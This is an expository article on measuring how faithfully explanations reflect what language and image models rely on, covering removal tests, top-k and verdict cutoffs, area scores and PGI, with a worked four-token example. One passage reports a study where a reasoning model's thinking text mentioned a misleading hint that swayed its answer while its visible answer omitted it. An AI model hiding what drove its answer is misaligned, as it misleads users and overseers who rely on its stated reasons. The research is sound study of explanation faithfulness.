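# Threshold-free evaluation of explanation faithfulness and the problem of arbitrary cutoffs

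## What a faithfulness score measures and where cutoffs enter

An explanation of a model's output is an account of why the model produced it. It might be a list of the words that mattered most when a classifier labeled a film review positive, or the paragraph of reasoning a chatbot wrote before its answer. People need explanations because a neural network computes its output through millions or billions of numerical operations, and nobody can read the reasons directly from those operations. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects what the model relied on.

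Most faithfulness scores depend on a cutoff, a number or rule that the evaluator picks in advance, such as how many of the top-ranked words to delete before running the model again. Evaluators who pick different cutoffs can get different scores for the same explanation, and can disagree about which of two explanations is better. Threshold-free evaluation is an attempt to score faithfulness without relying on a single cutoff.

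### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's actual reasons. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to distrust it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing, regardless of whether the prediction is correct or the explanation is faithful.

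The distinction rules out some obvious ways of measuring faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot rate it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. For similar reasons, nobody can write down the correct explanations in advance and grade against them. Measuring whether explanations help users does not work either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing, so they would trust the model more often when it was right and do better at their task, even though none of the highlights had anything to do with how the model decided.

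### Four kinds of explanation

An attribution is a list of numbers showing how important each input feature is to one output. In text, the features are usually tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) reviews the main ways to produce attributions. Some methods delete or mask a token and record the change in the output. Others use gradients, which measure how sharply the output responds to tiny changes in a token's numerical representation. LIME, which appears often in this literature, fits a simple model to the complicated model's behaviour around a single input and takes the importance values from the simple model.

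A rationale is a set of input features, without scores, offered as the reason for an output. Some systems produce rationales directly, using one module to select snippets of text and another to make the prediction from them. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) regard such rationales as faithful by construction because theenclosed snippets are all the predicting module receives. Their paper, *ERASER*, presents a benchmark of seven text datasets with human-marked evidence. More often, a rationale is derived from an attribution. The usual rule is to take the *k* features with the highest values, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) note in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*.

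A circuit is a subset of a network's internal components and connections that researchers claim produces some behaviour. It explains the behaviour through the network's internals rather than its input. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses circuit tracing to study the internal mechanisms of Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anyone who proposes a circuit must decide how much of the network to include.

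A model's written explanations include justifications given with or after an answer, and chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering. Evaluators cannot delete a written explanation from the input as they would a highlighted word, so they often plant something in the input and check whether the explanation mentions it. For example, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced an open-weight reasoning model's answer. In 55.4% of them, the model's thinking text contained keywords referring to the hint, but the visible answer did not mention it.

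### The removal test

Nobody can observe the true reasons for a model's output, so evaluators test one of their consequences. If the output depended on certain features, removing them should change it. The evaluator records the model's score for its answer, removes the features the explanation picks out, runs the same model on what remains and compares the two scores. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, report that most faithfulness metrics work by removing or retaining the important tokens. The test doesn't require a human to judge what the right reasons would be, and it applies to a model's wrong answers as readily as to its correct ones.

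The score is still a proxy for faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg trace tests of this kind to an assumption that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. They don't endorse this assumption, and it can easily fail. If a review contains both "superb" and "brilliant", and the classifier needs only one of them to call it positive, deleting either word alone will barely move the classifier's score, even though the model uses both. Sun adds that removal can produce text unlike what the model normally handles, can take away useful context, and probes only one kind of dependence between explanation and prediction. A low faithfulness score can therefore result from either a bad explanation or a bad test.

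DeYoung and colleagues gave the removal test the two forms that researchers now use most. Write $m(x)_j$ for the probability that model $m$ assigns to class $j$ on input $x$, where $j$ is the class that the model predicts for the full input. Let $r$ be the rationale and $x \setminus r$ the input without it. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

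Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's probability for class $j$ when the selected features are removed, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only the selected features are kept, and lower is better, despite the name. In both formulas, $j$ remains the class the model originally predicted, even if its prediction changes after the removal. Either quantity can be negative. A negative comprehensiveness means that removing the selected features made the model more confident in its original prediction.

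Comprehensiveness tests whether the prediction depends on the chosen features, and sufficiency tests whether those features are enough to support it. In the review with "superb" and "brilliant", a rationale containing only "superb" would do well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues show that the two measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They attribute the conflict to the explanations, because a set of words alone does not specify which of the two claims is meant.

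*ERASER* shows that one explanation method can score higher than another on plausibility but lower on faithfulness. On its movie reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared LIME with attention weights, the internal numbers that set how strongly each token feeds into the model's summary of the text. Attention overlapped more with the passages that people had marked, scoring 0.417 against LIME's 0.280, but scored lower on comprehensiveness, with 0.129 against 0.187. The contrast was sharper on a dataset of medical trial reports, where attention scored 0.506 for agreement and gradients scored 0.016, yet attention's comprehensiveness was −0.002, no better than that of random scores. However, the model for that dataset classified poorly, and DeYoung and colleagues observe that weak models leave only marginal differences between methods. The movie reviews are safer evidence because the model classified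 them almost perfectly.

### Selection cutoffs and verdict cutoffs

The formulas above take a set of features, but an attribution gives each feature a score. To compute an attribution's comprehensiveness, an evaluator must first use those scores to select a set. The selection cutoff is the rule for choosing it, such as taking the top *k* features, the top 20%, or every feature that scores above some value. DeYoung and colleagues set *k* for each dataset to the average length of its human-marked rationales, and conceded that the conversion "forces us to pick a particular threshold k".

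Their choice is a sensible convention, but the number of words a person would highlight in a review has little to do with how many the model relied on, which could be two or forty. Averaging over a dataset adds another mismatch, because a review whose verdict depends on one phrase gets the same *k* as one whose verdict builds up gradually. Human expectations therefore still affect a measure that was supposed to exclude them, although only through the number of tokens and not through which tokens they are.

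A verdict cutoff, applied at the end of the procedure, turns a measured quantity into yes or no. Under the most familiar one, a removal counts only if it flips the model's answer. With two possible answers, the probability of the original answer must fall below one half, so a drop from 0.90 to 0.55 doesn't count but a smaller drop from 0.55 to 0.45 does.

A score can contain a selection cutoff, a verdict cutoff, or both. Chan and colleagues describe a metric that has both because it deletes only the most important token, which fixes *k* at one, and checks whether the predicted label changes. Another metric in their study deletes tokens in ranked order and reports the smallest fraction that changes the label, so it needs no chosen *k* but still uses the flip rule. Comprehensiveness at a fixed *k* has only a selection cutoff. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic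 Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) addresses the selection cutoff by averaging over many values of *k*, but it keeps the verdict cutoff because it records each removal as 0 or 1 according to whether the prediction changed.

Metrics built so differently can disagree about the same sentence. Chan and colleagues scored four attributions of one classifier's output for a short film review. LIME's attribution ranked first on the smallest fraction of tokens whose removal flips the label and last on sufficiency. The reverse was true of an attribution made by omitting one word at a time. Cutoffs cannot be the only cause of this disagreement, because one metric deletes the important words and the other keeps only those words.

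The effect of a verdict cutoff is easier to isolate when everything else stays the same. Sousa, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialChain*, had a language model judge the reasoning of nine systems that answer questions about images. The judge gave each piece of reasoning a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers flagged correct answers whose reasoning scored at or below a cutoff. They then moved the cutoff and left the scores alone:

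| System | Share flagged at 0.4 | Share flagged at 0.5 | Share flagged at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.000 | 0.246 | 0.246 |
| GLM-4.1-9B | 0.003 | 0.453 | 0.455 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | 0.029 | 0.222 | 0.227 |

At a cutoff of 0.4, GLM-4.1-9B looks better than the fine-tuned Qwen model, but at 0.5 its flagged share is about twice as large. The share jumps because the judge's scores cluster on a few values. Sousa and colleagues defend 0.5 because the rates hardly change between 0.5 and 0.6, and because lower cutoffs barely separate most of the systems. That is a reasonable defence of cutoffs above 0.5, but the flagged shares still depend heavily on whether a middling score counts as a failure. Their judge also compares the reasoning with a structured description of the image, not with what the model relied on. The table therefore illustrates how a verdict cutoff behaves but is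 weak evidence about faithfulness in the sense used here.

When explanations are written text, a classifier can decide whether each one counts as faithful. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares three ways to decide whether a chain of thought acknowledges a hint as a reason for the answer, and defines a separate faithfulness rate for each.

Jacovi and Goldberg object to yes-or-no verdicts on more general grounds. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning and loses information, so the two will differ on some inputs. Under a strict standard, a critic can always find such an input and declare the method unfaithful. They ask instead for degrees of faithfulness, so researchers can say when a method is faithful enough for a given purpose.

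A cutoff is arbitrary only when neither the model, the explanation nor its use fixes it. If a lender's system refuses every applicant whose predicted risk of default exceeds a set limit, that limit is part of the decision, and a removal that moves the applicant across it changes the outcome in a way that matters. If the lender's refusal letters always name the same number of reasons, *k* is that number. An explanation that arrives as a set of words needs no selection cutoff. Shanklin and colleagues argue more generally that requiring faithfulness does not settle what an explanation claims or which comparisons should test it, so an evaluator has to justify those choices from the setting in which people will use the explanation.

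By this standard, a *k* of five is arbitrary if the evaluator simply took it from an earlier paper. The choice hardly matters if every reasonable *k* gives the same ranking, but it becomes a problem when another, equally defensible *k* would have reversed the result.

### Two senses of "threshold-free"

A threshold-free score does not depend on a single chosen cutoff. Researchers achieve this in two quite different ways, but readers can miss the difference because both are called threshold-free.

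An evaluator can average over several cutoffs instead of choosing one. The evaluator removes a few features, then more, and averages the falls in the model's score. DeYoung and colleagues did this for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens, and such averages are called area scores. Later papers keep the two measures but change the cutoffs. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses 10 to 50% in steps of ten. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses the top one to five tokens for short texts and the top 1 to 5% for long ones, partly to limit the number of model runs. In a text of 300 tokens, the largest removal would take out 150 tokens under the first two schemes and 15 under the third. Averaging still requires selecting a set of features at each cutoff, and under these rules only the order of the features affects the score. An attribution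 of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gets the same score as one of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 if both rank the features in the same order.

The other way is to use the values directly, without forming a set. An evaluator can perturb the input at random, use the attribution to predict how much the output will change, and compare that prediction with the actual change. The two attributions just mentioned would generally score differently on this test, because they imply different changes. Soft erasure also uses the values, by randomly masking parts of each token's vector in proportion to the token's importance instead of deleting whole tokens.

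An evaluator can likewise report results across a range of verdict cutoffs, or skip the verdict and keep the underlying number. Sun describes work on written explanations that took the second approach, in which researchers measured how far the answer probabilities shifted instead of whether the answer flipped.

### A four-token example

These differences are easy to compute in a small invented example, which later sections also use. A model reads four tokens, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and gives its answer a probability of 0.90. The table shows how that probability changes when an evaluator removes tokens.

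| Removed tokens | Fall in probability | Probability that remains |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.90 |
| *a* | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| *b* | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| *c* | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| *a*, *b* | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| *a*, *c* | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| *b*, *c* | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| *a*, *b*, *c* | 0.75 | 0.15 |

Removing *d* makes no difference, whether alone or along with other tokens. Removing *b* alone causes a fall of 0.10 and removing *c* alone a fall of 0.05, but removing both causes a fall of 0.70. As with "superb" and "brilliant" in the earlier example, the model needs only one of the two, so the assumption of independent contributions fails here.

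Two methods have produced attributions for this output.

| | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Attribution B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |

Attribution A puts the tokens in the order *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, and attribution B in the order *b*, *c*, *a*, *d*. To find the comprehensiveness of A, an evaluator needs a selection cutoff. With the top two tokens, the rationale is *a* and *b*. Removing them leaves a probability of 0.55, so

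$$\text{comprehensiveness of A at } k = 2 \;=\; 0.90 - 0.55 \;=\; 0.35.$$

In a task with only two possible answers, the model keeps its original answer at 0.55, so an evaluator who counted only flips would record a zero for the same removal.

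## Why scores at a fixed top-k are hard to compare

In the four-token example, attribution A scores higher than attribution B on comprehensiveness when the evaluator removes only one token (*k* = 1). At *k* = 2, B scores twice as high as A, because removing its top two tokens, *b* and *c*, lowers the model's probability by 0.70. The table gives comprehensiveness and sufficiency at each cutoff (for sufficiency, lower is better).

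| *k* | Comprehensiveness of A | Comprehensiveness of B | Sufficiency of A | Sufficiency of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

A wins on comprehensiveness at *k* = 1, and B wins at *k* = 2. The winners are reversed on sufficiency. None of these margins is small, so an evaluator who ran only one of the four tests would report a clear winner.

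The reversals happen because the model needs *b* or *c* but not both. B ranks *b* first, and removing it alone does little because *c* is still there. At *k* = 2, B removes both and the probability drops sharply. On sufficiency, B does better at *k* = 1 because it keeps *b*, while A keeps only *a* and loses both *b* and *c*. A does better at *k* = 2 because it keeps *a* and one of the pair, which is nearly everything the model needs, while B keeps two tokens that duplicate each other.

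If the tokens contributed independently, the fall for a set would be the sum of the falls for its members. Because A ranks the tokens in order of their individual falls, it would also win at *k* = 2, by 0.40 to 0.15. But even without interaction, the winner can change with *k* if both rankings contain mistakes. Suppose four tokens have independent effects of 0.30, 0.20, 0.15 and 0. One method ranks the strongest token first and the one with no effect second. Another ranks the 0.20 token first and the 0.15 token second. The first method wins by 0.30 to 0.20 at *k* = 1 and loses by 0.30 to 0.35 at *k* = 2.

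Shanklin and colleagues call two criteria rank-non-equivalent if they can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Comprehensiveness at *k* = 1 and comprehensiveness at *k* = 2 can do this, so they are better understood as different tests than as two measurements of the same quantity.

The last row of the table shows another limitation. A and B order *a*, *b* and *c* differently, but at *k* = 3 they select the same set and tie on both measures. The order of tokens within the set doesn't affect a top-*k* score, and neither does the order below the cut. At *k* = 1, for example, A would still score 0.30 if it ranked the useless token *d* second.

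People who use explanations care about the order of the top features. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 21 said the set of top features was the most critical information they relied on, and 18 said they also looked carefully at the order within it.

### Selecting by number, share or score

The simplest selection rule takes the same number of features, *k*, from every input, whatever its length. In e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, report that its inputs run from 5 to 113 tokens, with an average of 21. Removing five tokens would erase the shortest input but only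 about 4% of the longest. Kamp et al. also point out that a fixed *k* can exclude a token that scored almost as high as the last one selected, or include weak tokens to reach *k*.

A fixed k can also make comparisons between different kinds of explanation unequal. If one method ranks phrases and another ranks single tokens, the top three phrases usually contain more than three tokens. Sun corrects for this by counting the unique tokens in the top phrases for each input and removing the same number of tokens for the other methods.

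Taking a fixed share of each input deals with length more evenly, but the number of words that matter need not grow with length. If the prediction for a 300-word review depends on one phrase, removing 20% of the review takes out 60 words. Almost any competent method will include the phrase among those 60, so the test barely distinguishes between methods. Scores at different shares are not comparable either. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) notes that comprehensiveness naturally rises and sufficiency falls as the share grows. A method with a comprehensiveness of 0.4 at 20% may therefore be no better than one with 0.3 at 10%.

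The remaining rule selects every feature whose score exceeds some value, such as 0.1. This lets the size of the set vary with the input, but it requires 0.1 to mean the same thing everywhere. Kamp and colleagues observe that scores tend to shrink as sentences get longer. If a method's scores add up to 1, the average score is about 0.05 in a 21-token input and below 0.01 in a 113-token input.

Methods also use different scales. Of the data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 24 said that importance values from different methods were not directly comparable. LIME's values are the coefficients of its simple model, while SHAP divides the original model's output among the features. In the four-token example, a cutoff of 0.1 selects *a*, *b* and *c* from attribution A, for a comprehensiveness of 0.75. Dividing every number in A by four leaves the order and proportions unchanged,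 but now only *a* passes the cutoff and comprehensiveness drops to 0.30. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) defines the sparsity of an explanation as the share of tokens scoring at least 0.1 in absolute value, so rescaling an explanation could change its sparsity too.

Papers have used very different values of *k*. Kamp and colleagues list earlier work that used 1 and 2, 6, and 11 features, along with a score cutoff of 0.1. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024), a comparison of explanations for text summaries, starts at 2 and allows larger values for longer articles. Some of these choices have a reason, such as in the study that used 1 and 2, which tested for specific shortcut cues in a controlled experiment, where a small *k* makes sense. Papers also differ in whether they rank features by signed score or by absolute size. With absolute size, a word that counted against the prediction can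 enter the top *k*, and removing it may raise the model's probability for that prediction.

Tests at a chosen *k* remain in use. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) defines sufficiency and comprehensiveness at a single *k*. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) applies top-*k* removal and retention to language models with up to 32 billion parameters, replacing the token vectors with zeros. In *F-Fidelity* (2024), Zheng, Shirani and colleagues argue that earlier work overlooked how strongly removal scores depend on the size of the explanation. They write that without a known correct explanation, it is unclear what fraction of the input an evaluator should remove.

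### Top-k agreement between methods

The same cutoff appears when researchers ask whether two attribution methods agree. Krishna and colleagues define feature agreement as the share of top features that two explanations have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\,\text{top}_k(E_1) \cap \text{top}_k(E_2)\,|}{k}$$

Rank agreement is stricter, because a shared feature counts only if it has the same position in both rankings. Two other versions also require matching signs. All of these measures compare explanations with each other, not with the model, so two methods can agree perfectly and both be unfaithful.

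For attributions A and B, feature agreement is 0 at *k* = 1, 0.5 at *k* = 2 and 1 at *k* = 3. Some of that rise is automatic, since two sets that each contain every feature must be identical. Two random rankings of *n* features have an expected feature agreement of *k*/*n*, a useful baseline for published figures. Krishna and colleagues used *k* = 5 on COMPAS, a criminal-defendant dataset with seven features. Any two sets of five out of seven features share at least three, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6, and random rankings would average about 0.71. On news articles they used *k* = 11, a quarter of the average length, so chance agreement is roughly 0.25. Two gradient methods scored 0.61 on the articles, which is well above chance, but the same score on COMPAS would have been below chance.

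On COMPAS, by contrast, rank agreement fell as *k* increased. Still, Krishna and colleagues found that plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad and disagreed strongly with integrated gradients for every *k*, agreement measure and model they tried on that dataset. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, while integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one.

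Kamp and colleagues found less stable results on e-SNLI, where they compared six attribution methods with each other and with words people had highlighted. Methods that perturb the input, such as LIME, matched the human choices better at small *k*, while gradient methods needed a larger *k* to do comparably well. The researchers then let *k* vary by choosing tokens that scored above both their neighbours and the sentence average. This selected an average of about 4.5 tokens for one version of SHAP and 7.3 for integrated gradients. Under this rule, the advantage that perturbation methods and plain gradients had at a fixed *k* disappeared.

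The size of the change depended on the fixed *k* used as the baseline. For gradients multiplied by the input, the flexible rule raised agreement with other methods by 0.10 compared with *k* = 1, but by only 0.01 compared with *k* = 5. These results cover agreement and plausibility for one model on one task, so they do not show that the methods' faithfulness rankings would also change. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) cautions more generally that too small a *k* leaves important tokens out of the comparison, while too large a *k* adds unimportant ones and inflates agreement.

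### PGI and PGU

For tables of data, such as loan applications, evaluators often disturb features instead of deleting them. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, include two measures of this kind in a public benchmark of attribution methods. Prediction gap on important features, or PGI, is the average change in the model's output when the evaluator perturbs the top features:

$$\text{PGI} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|f(x) - f(x')|\,\big]$$

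Here $f(x)$ is the original output and $x'$ is a copy of the input with random changes to the top features. Because of the absolute value, a rise in the model's output counts as much as a fall. Prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) applies the same formula to the remaining features. A faithful attribution should have a high PGI and a low PGU.

PGI and PGU are closely related to comprehensiveness and sufficiency. *In-Context Explainers* (2023) adapts them to text by deleting words instead of adding noise, which makes PGI the absolute value of comprehensiveness and PGU the absolute value of sufficiency. On the four-token example, the adapted versions would give the same numbers as the first table, including the reversals.

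A reported PGI can refer to two quantities. *Accurate estimation of feature importance faithfulness for tree models* (2024) explains that some researchers compute it for a fixed set of top features, while others, including Agarwal and colleagues, average it over many sets. *Explaining Human Activity Recognition with SHAP* (2024) uses a chosen *k*, with body points as the features. Comparing PGI values across papers therefore requires checking which version each paper used.

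PGI can also fail to distinguish explanations of different quality, despite the averaging. Agarwal and colleagues tested methods on a logistic regression model of credit data, where the coefficients give a correct ranking of the features. Gradients reproduced that ranking perfectly and LIME put only 68% of its top features in the right positions, yet both methods had a PGI of 0.076 and a PGU of 0.073. PGI did separate both methods from random explanations, which scored 0.039.

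The score also depends on the amount of noise used to perturb the features. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) considers a model that outputs 1 if one feature is above zero and doesn't use a second feature. Perturbing the second feature doesn't change the output, so an explanation that ranks it first gets a PGI of zero, as it should. But the correct explanation also gets zero until the noise is large enough to push the first feature across the boundary.

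### Rankings that change and rankings that hold

Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, provide a clear published reversal on a faithfulness score. They trained a neural network on spambase, a dataset for detecting spam email, and explained its outputs with integrated gradients. That method needs a baseline, the reference input from which it measures each feature's contribution. The researchers compared four baselines and a set of random explanations, using PGI with Gaussian noise. The winner changed twice:

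| Features perturbed | Baseline with the highest PGI |
|---|---|
| 11 or fewer | examples from the opposite class |
| 12 to 41 | a sample of the training data |
| more than 41 | the median of each feature |

A different baseline wins at each of the cutoffs of 10, 20 and 50 features, so an evaluator's recommendation depends on which *k* they test. Barr and colleagues comment that the choice of *k* has no theoretical motivation.

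This result may not generalise far, because it comes from one dataset and one network, and the candidates are versions of the same method, which may be closer in quality than unrelated methods would be. PGI may also be unreliable. At one value of *k*, the random explanations scored higher than the median baseline, which scored highest at larger values. The ranking also changed when the researchers used a different kind of perturbation. In a separate test, they shuffled a growing share of correct explanations, and PGI did not fall steadily as it should have. Some of the crossings may therefore come from flaws in PGI more than from real differences in which features the explanations ranked highly.

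Other studies found rankings that held. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) scored SHAP and LIME on five models after removing 3, 5, 10, 41 and 82 features. LIME had the higher fidelity score on every model up to 41 features, and at 82 the two were within 0.001 of each other. The results for the neural network show how much the gap varied:

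| Features removed | SHAP | LIME | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.839 | 0.984 | 0.145 |
| 5 | 0.807 | 0.976 | 0.169 |
| 10 | 0.734 | 0.957 | 0.223 |
| 41 | 0.703 | 0.773 | 0.070 |
| 82 | 0.735 | 0.734 | −0.001 |

A paper that used 10 features would report a gap three times as large as one that used 41. For another model, a set of boosted decision trees, the scores stayed between 0.620 and 0.622 for both methods at every level. The two methods ranked in the same order there, but the differences were too small for the ranking to mean much.

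*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) compared features chosen by ExIFFI, a method for explaining anomaly detectors, with features chosen at random. ExIFFI's features changed the model's score more at every *k*, but the ratio between the two changes fell from 23.8 at *k* = 1 to 12.2 at *k* = 20. The study attributes the decline to chance, since a larger random set is more likely to include an important feature. Random selection is also easy to beat, and a method can beat it at every *k* but still rank above a strong competitor at some values of *k* and below it at others.

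*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) compared explanation methods while varying how many features each explanation could use. It measured the error on inputs that matched the explanation's conditions. One method had a larger error than two others at every size on every benchmark, by a factor of about 1.3 on two of the datasets. Here *k* limits the number of features in the explanation, not the number an evaluator removes, so the result is only indirect evidence about removal tests.

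A ranking is more likely to stay the same when *k* changes if one method is much better than the other, but a score at a single *k* cannot establish that. Zheng and colleagues therefore check rankings at individual removal levels and across all levels together. Testing several levels shows whether the order changes, and researchers can then average the scores into a single number.

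## Averaging over cutoffs: the area under a perturbation curve

To compute an area score for a single output, the evaluator follows five steps:

1. Rank the input's features by attribution, highest first.
2. Run the model on the full input and record its score for the answer.
3. Remove the top-ranked feature or group of features, put the chosen replacement in its place, run the model again and record the new score.
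4. Remove the next group as well, record the score, and continue to a chosen stopping point.
5. Average the recorded scores, or average how far each one fell below the first.

A perturbation curve plots the recorded scores against the share of features removed. If the ranking starts with the features the model relied on, the curve drops early, so the area under it is small and the area above it, up to the starting level, is large. Some papers report the area under the curve, for which lower is better, and others report the area above it, for which higher is better.

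### From pixel flipping to AUC-TP

Researchers first applied the idea to images. Pixel flipping, an early version, flipped the pixels of a black-and-white image in ranked order. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended it to colour photographs by replacing small squares, starting with the most relevant. They called their score the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

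$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

Here $f(x^{(k)})$ is the model's score after the evaluator replaces the first *k* squares, $L$ is the number of steps, and the angle brackets denote the average over all images. The term for *k* = 0 is always zero, so dividing by $L+1$ instead of $L$ makes every score slightly smaller without changing the ranking.

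Samek and colleagues replaced the first 100 squares with random colour values. Each square was 9 by 9 pixels, and together they covered 15.7% of an image. They stopped there because they cared only about the order of the highly relevant regions. They repeated the random replacement ten times, reasoning that a region is highly relevant if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, continue until the whole image is gone. Their deletion AUC (area under the curve) sets a fixed number of pixels to zero at each step. If $h_i$ is the probability of the class after step $i$ of $n$, joining the points with straight lines gives

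$$\text{deletion AUC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{h_{i-1}+h_i}{2}$$

and lower is better. Insertion AUC runs the other way. It starts from a blurred copy of the image, restores the real pixels in order of importance, and takes the area under the rising curve, so higher is better.

Petsiuk and colleagues restored patches onto a blurred canvas but deleted them by replacing them with a plain fill. Restoring patches onto a plain canvas can create false evidence, since a classifier may take an oval patch for a balloon, and blurring the canvas reduces this problem. Blurring works poorly for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. On photographs from ImageNet, both tests ranked four explanation methods in the same order for both networks they tried, with their own method, RISE, first.

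The tests can also favour different importance maps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that insertion favours spread-out maps, because these restore useful secondary information sooner, while deletion favours sharper ones. The paper, whose own method does best on deletion, argues that deletion is the better test because it starts from the real image, whereas insertion starts from an artificial one. This argument is fair for the early steps, but a full deletion run ends at the same black image from which the paper's insertion test begins.

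For text, DeYoung and colleagues had to deal with documents of very different lengths. Their fixed *k* also varied by dataset, which made scores incomparable across datasets, as *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) points out. DeYoung and colleagues therefore grouped tokens into bins by share of the text and defined an aggregate comprehensiveness:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|\mathcal{B}|}\Big(m(x)_j - m(x\setminus r_k)_j\Big)$$

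In this formula, $r_k$ contains all tokens up to and including bin $k$, and the five bins run from the top 1% of tokens to the top 50%. Aggregate sufficiency works the same way, except that the evaluator keeps $r_k$ instead of removing it.

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, wanted to avoid "an unjustified percentage of words" and used an evenly spaced grid. They masked 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100% of the tokens in every text, then measured the classifier's performance on the whole dataset at each level. Their score is the area under the threshold-performance curve, or AUC-TP:

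$$\text{AUC-TP} = \text{AUC}\big(\{(i,\; P(M(X^{i})))\}\big), \qquad i = 0, 10, \ldots, 100$$

where $X^i$ is the dataset with *i*% of its tokens masked, $M$ is the model and $P$ is the performance measure. The paper's own formula uses the fall in performance, which would make higher better. Its results treat lower as better, however, which fits the area under performance itself, as written here.

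Atanasova and colleagues measured performance with macro F1, which depends on the predicted labels and not on the model's confidence. AUC-TP therefore averages over selection cutoffs but still depends on a verdict cutoff. It also evaluates a method over a dataset, so it doesn't measure how faithful a single explanation is.

In their experiments with a Transformer, the best method scored 37.05 on e-SNLI, compared with 56.05 for a random ranking. On movie reviews, the best method scored 49.05, with a standard deviation of about 9 across training runs, and the random ranking scored 49.26. The test therefore provided no evidence that any of the methods beat chance on long reviews.

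### Averaging the four-token example

In the four-token example, removing all four tokens gives both attributions a comprehensiveness of 0.75. Averaging this with their scores at the first three cutoffs gives

$$\text{A: } \frac{0.30+0.35+0.75+0.75}{4} = 0.5375 \qquad \text{B: } \frac{0.10+0.70+0.75+0.75}{4} = 0.575$$

and B wins. Deletion AUC agrees, at about 0.456 for A and 0.419 for B, where lower is better.

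If another evaluator tests only *k* = 1 and *k* = 4 to save model runs, A averages 0.525 and B averages 0.425, so A wins by a larger margin than B did on the full grid. Both evaluators could call their score threshold-free because they averaged over cutoffs.

The results differ because every such average is a weighted average of top-*k* scores. If $C_k$ is the comprehensiveness at cutoff $k$, then

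$$\text{area score} = \sum_k w_k\, C_k$$

where the weights $w_k$ are zero or positive and add up to 1. An ordinary top-*k* test puts all the weight on one value of *k*. Shanklin and colleagues write AOPC as an equally weighted average over the first *k* ranked features, up to a number of steps $L$ that the evaluator fixes. Choosing $L$ amounts to giving every later cutoff a weight of zero.

A leads by 0.20 at *k* = 1 and B leads by 0.35 at *k* = 2. The attributions tie at *k* = 3 and *k* = 4, so only the weights on the first two cutoffs affect which one wins. A wins if *k* = 1 has more than 1.75 times the weight of *k* = 2, because 0.35 / 0.20 = 1.75. B therefore wins under the full average, which weights the two cutoffs equally, while A wins on the shorter grid, which gives *k* = 2 no weight. An evaluator who averages no longer has to choose a single cutoff but still has to choose the weights,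 and in this example they determine the winner.

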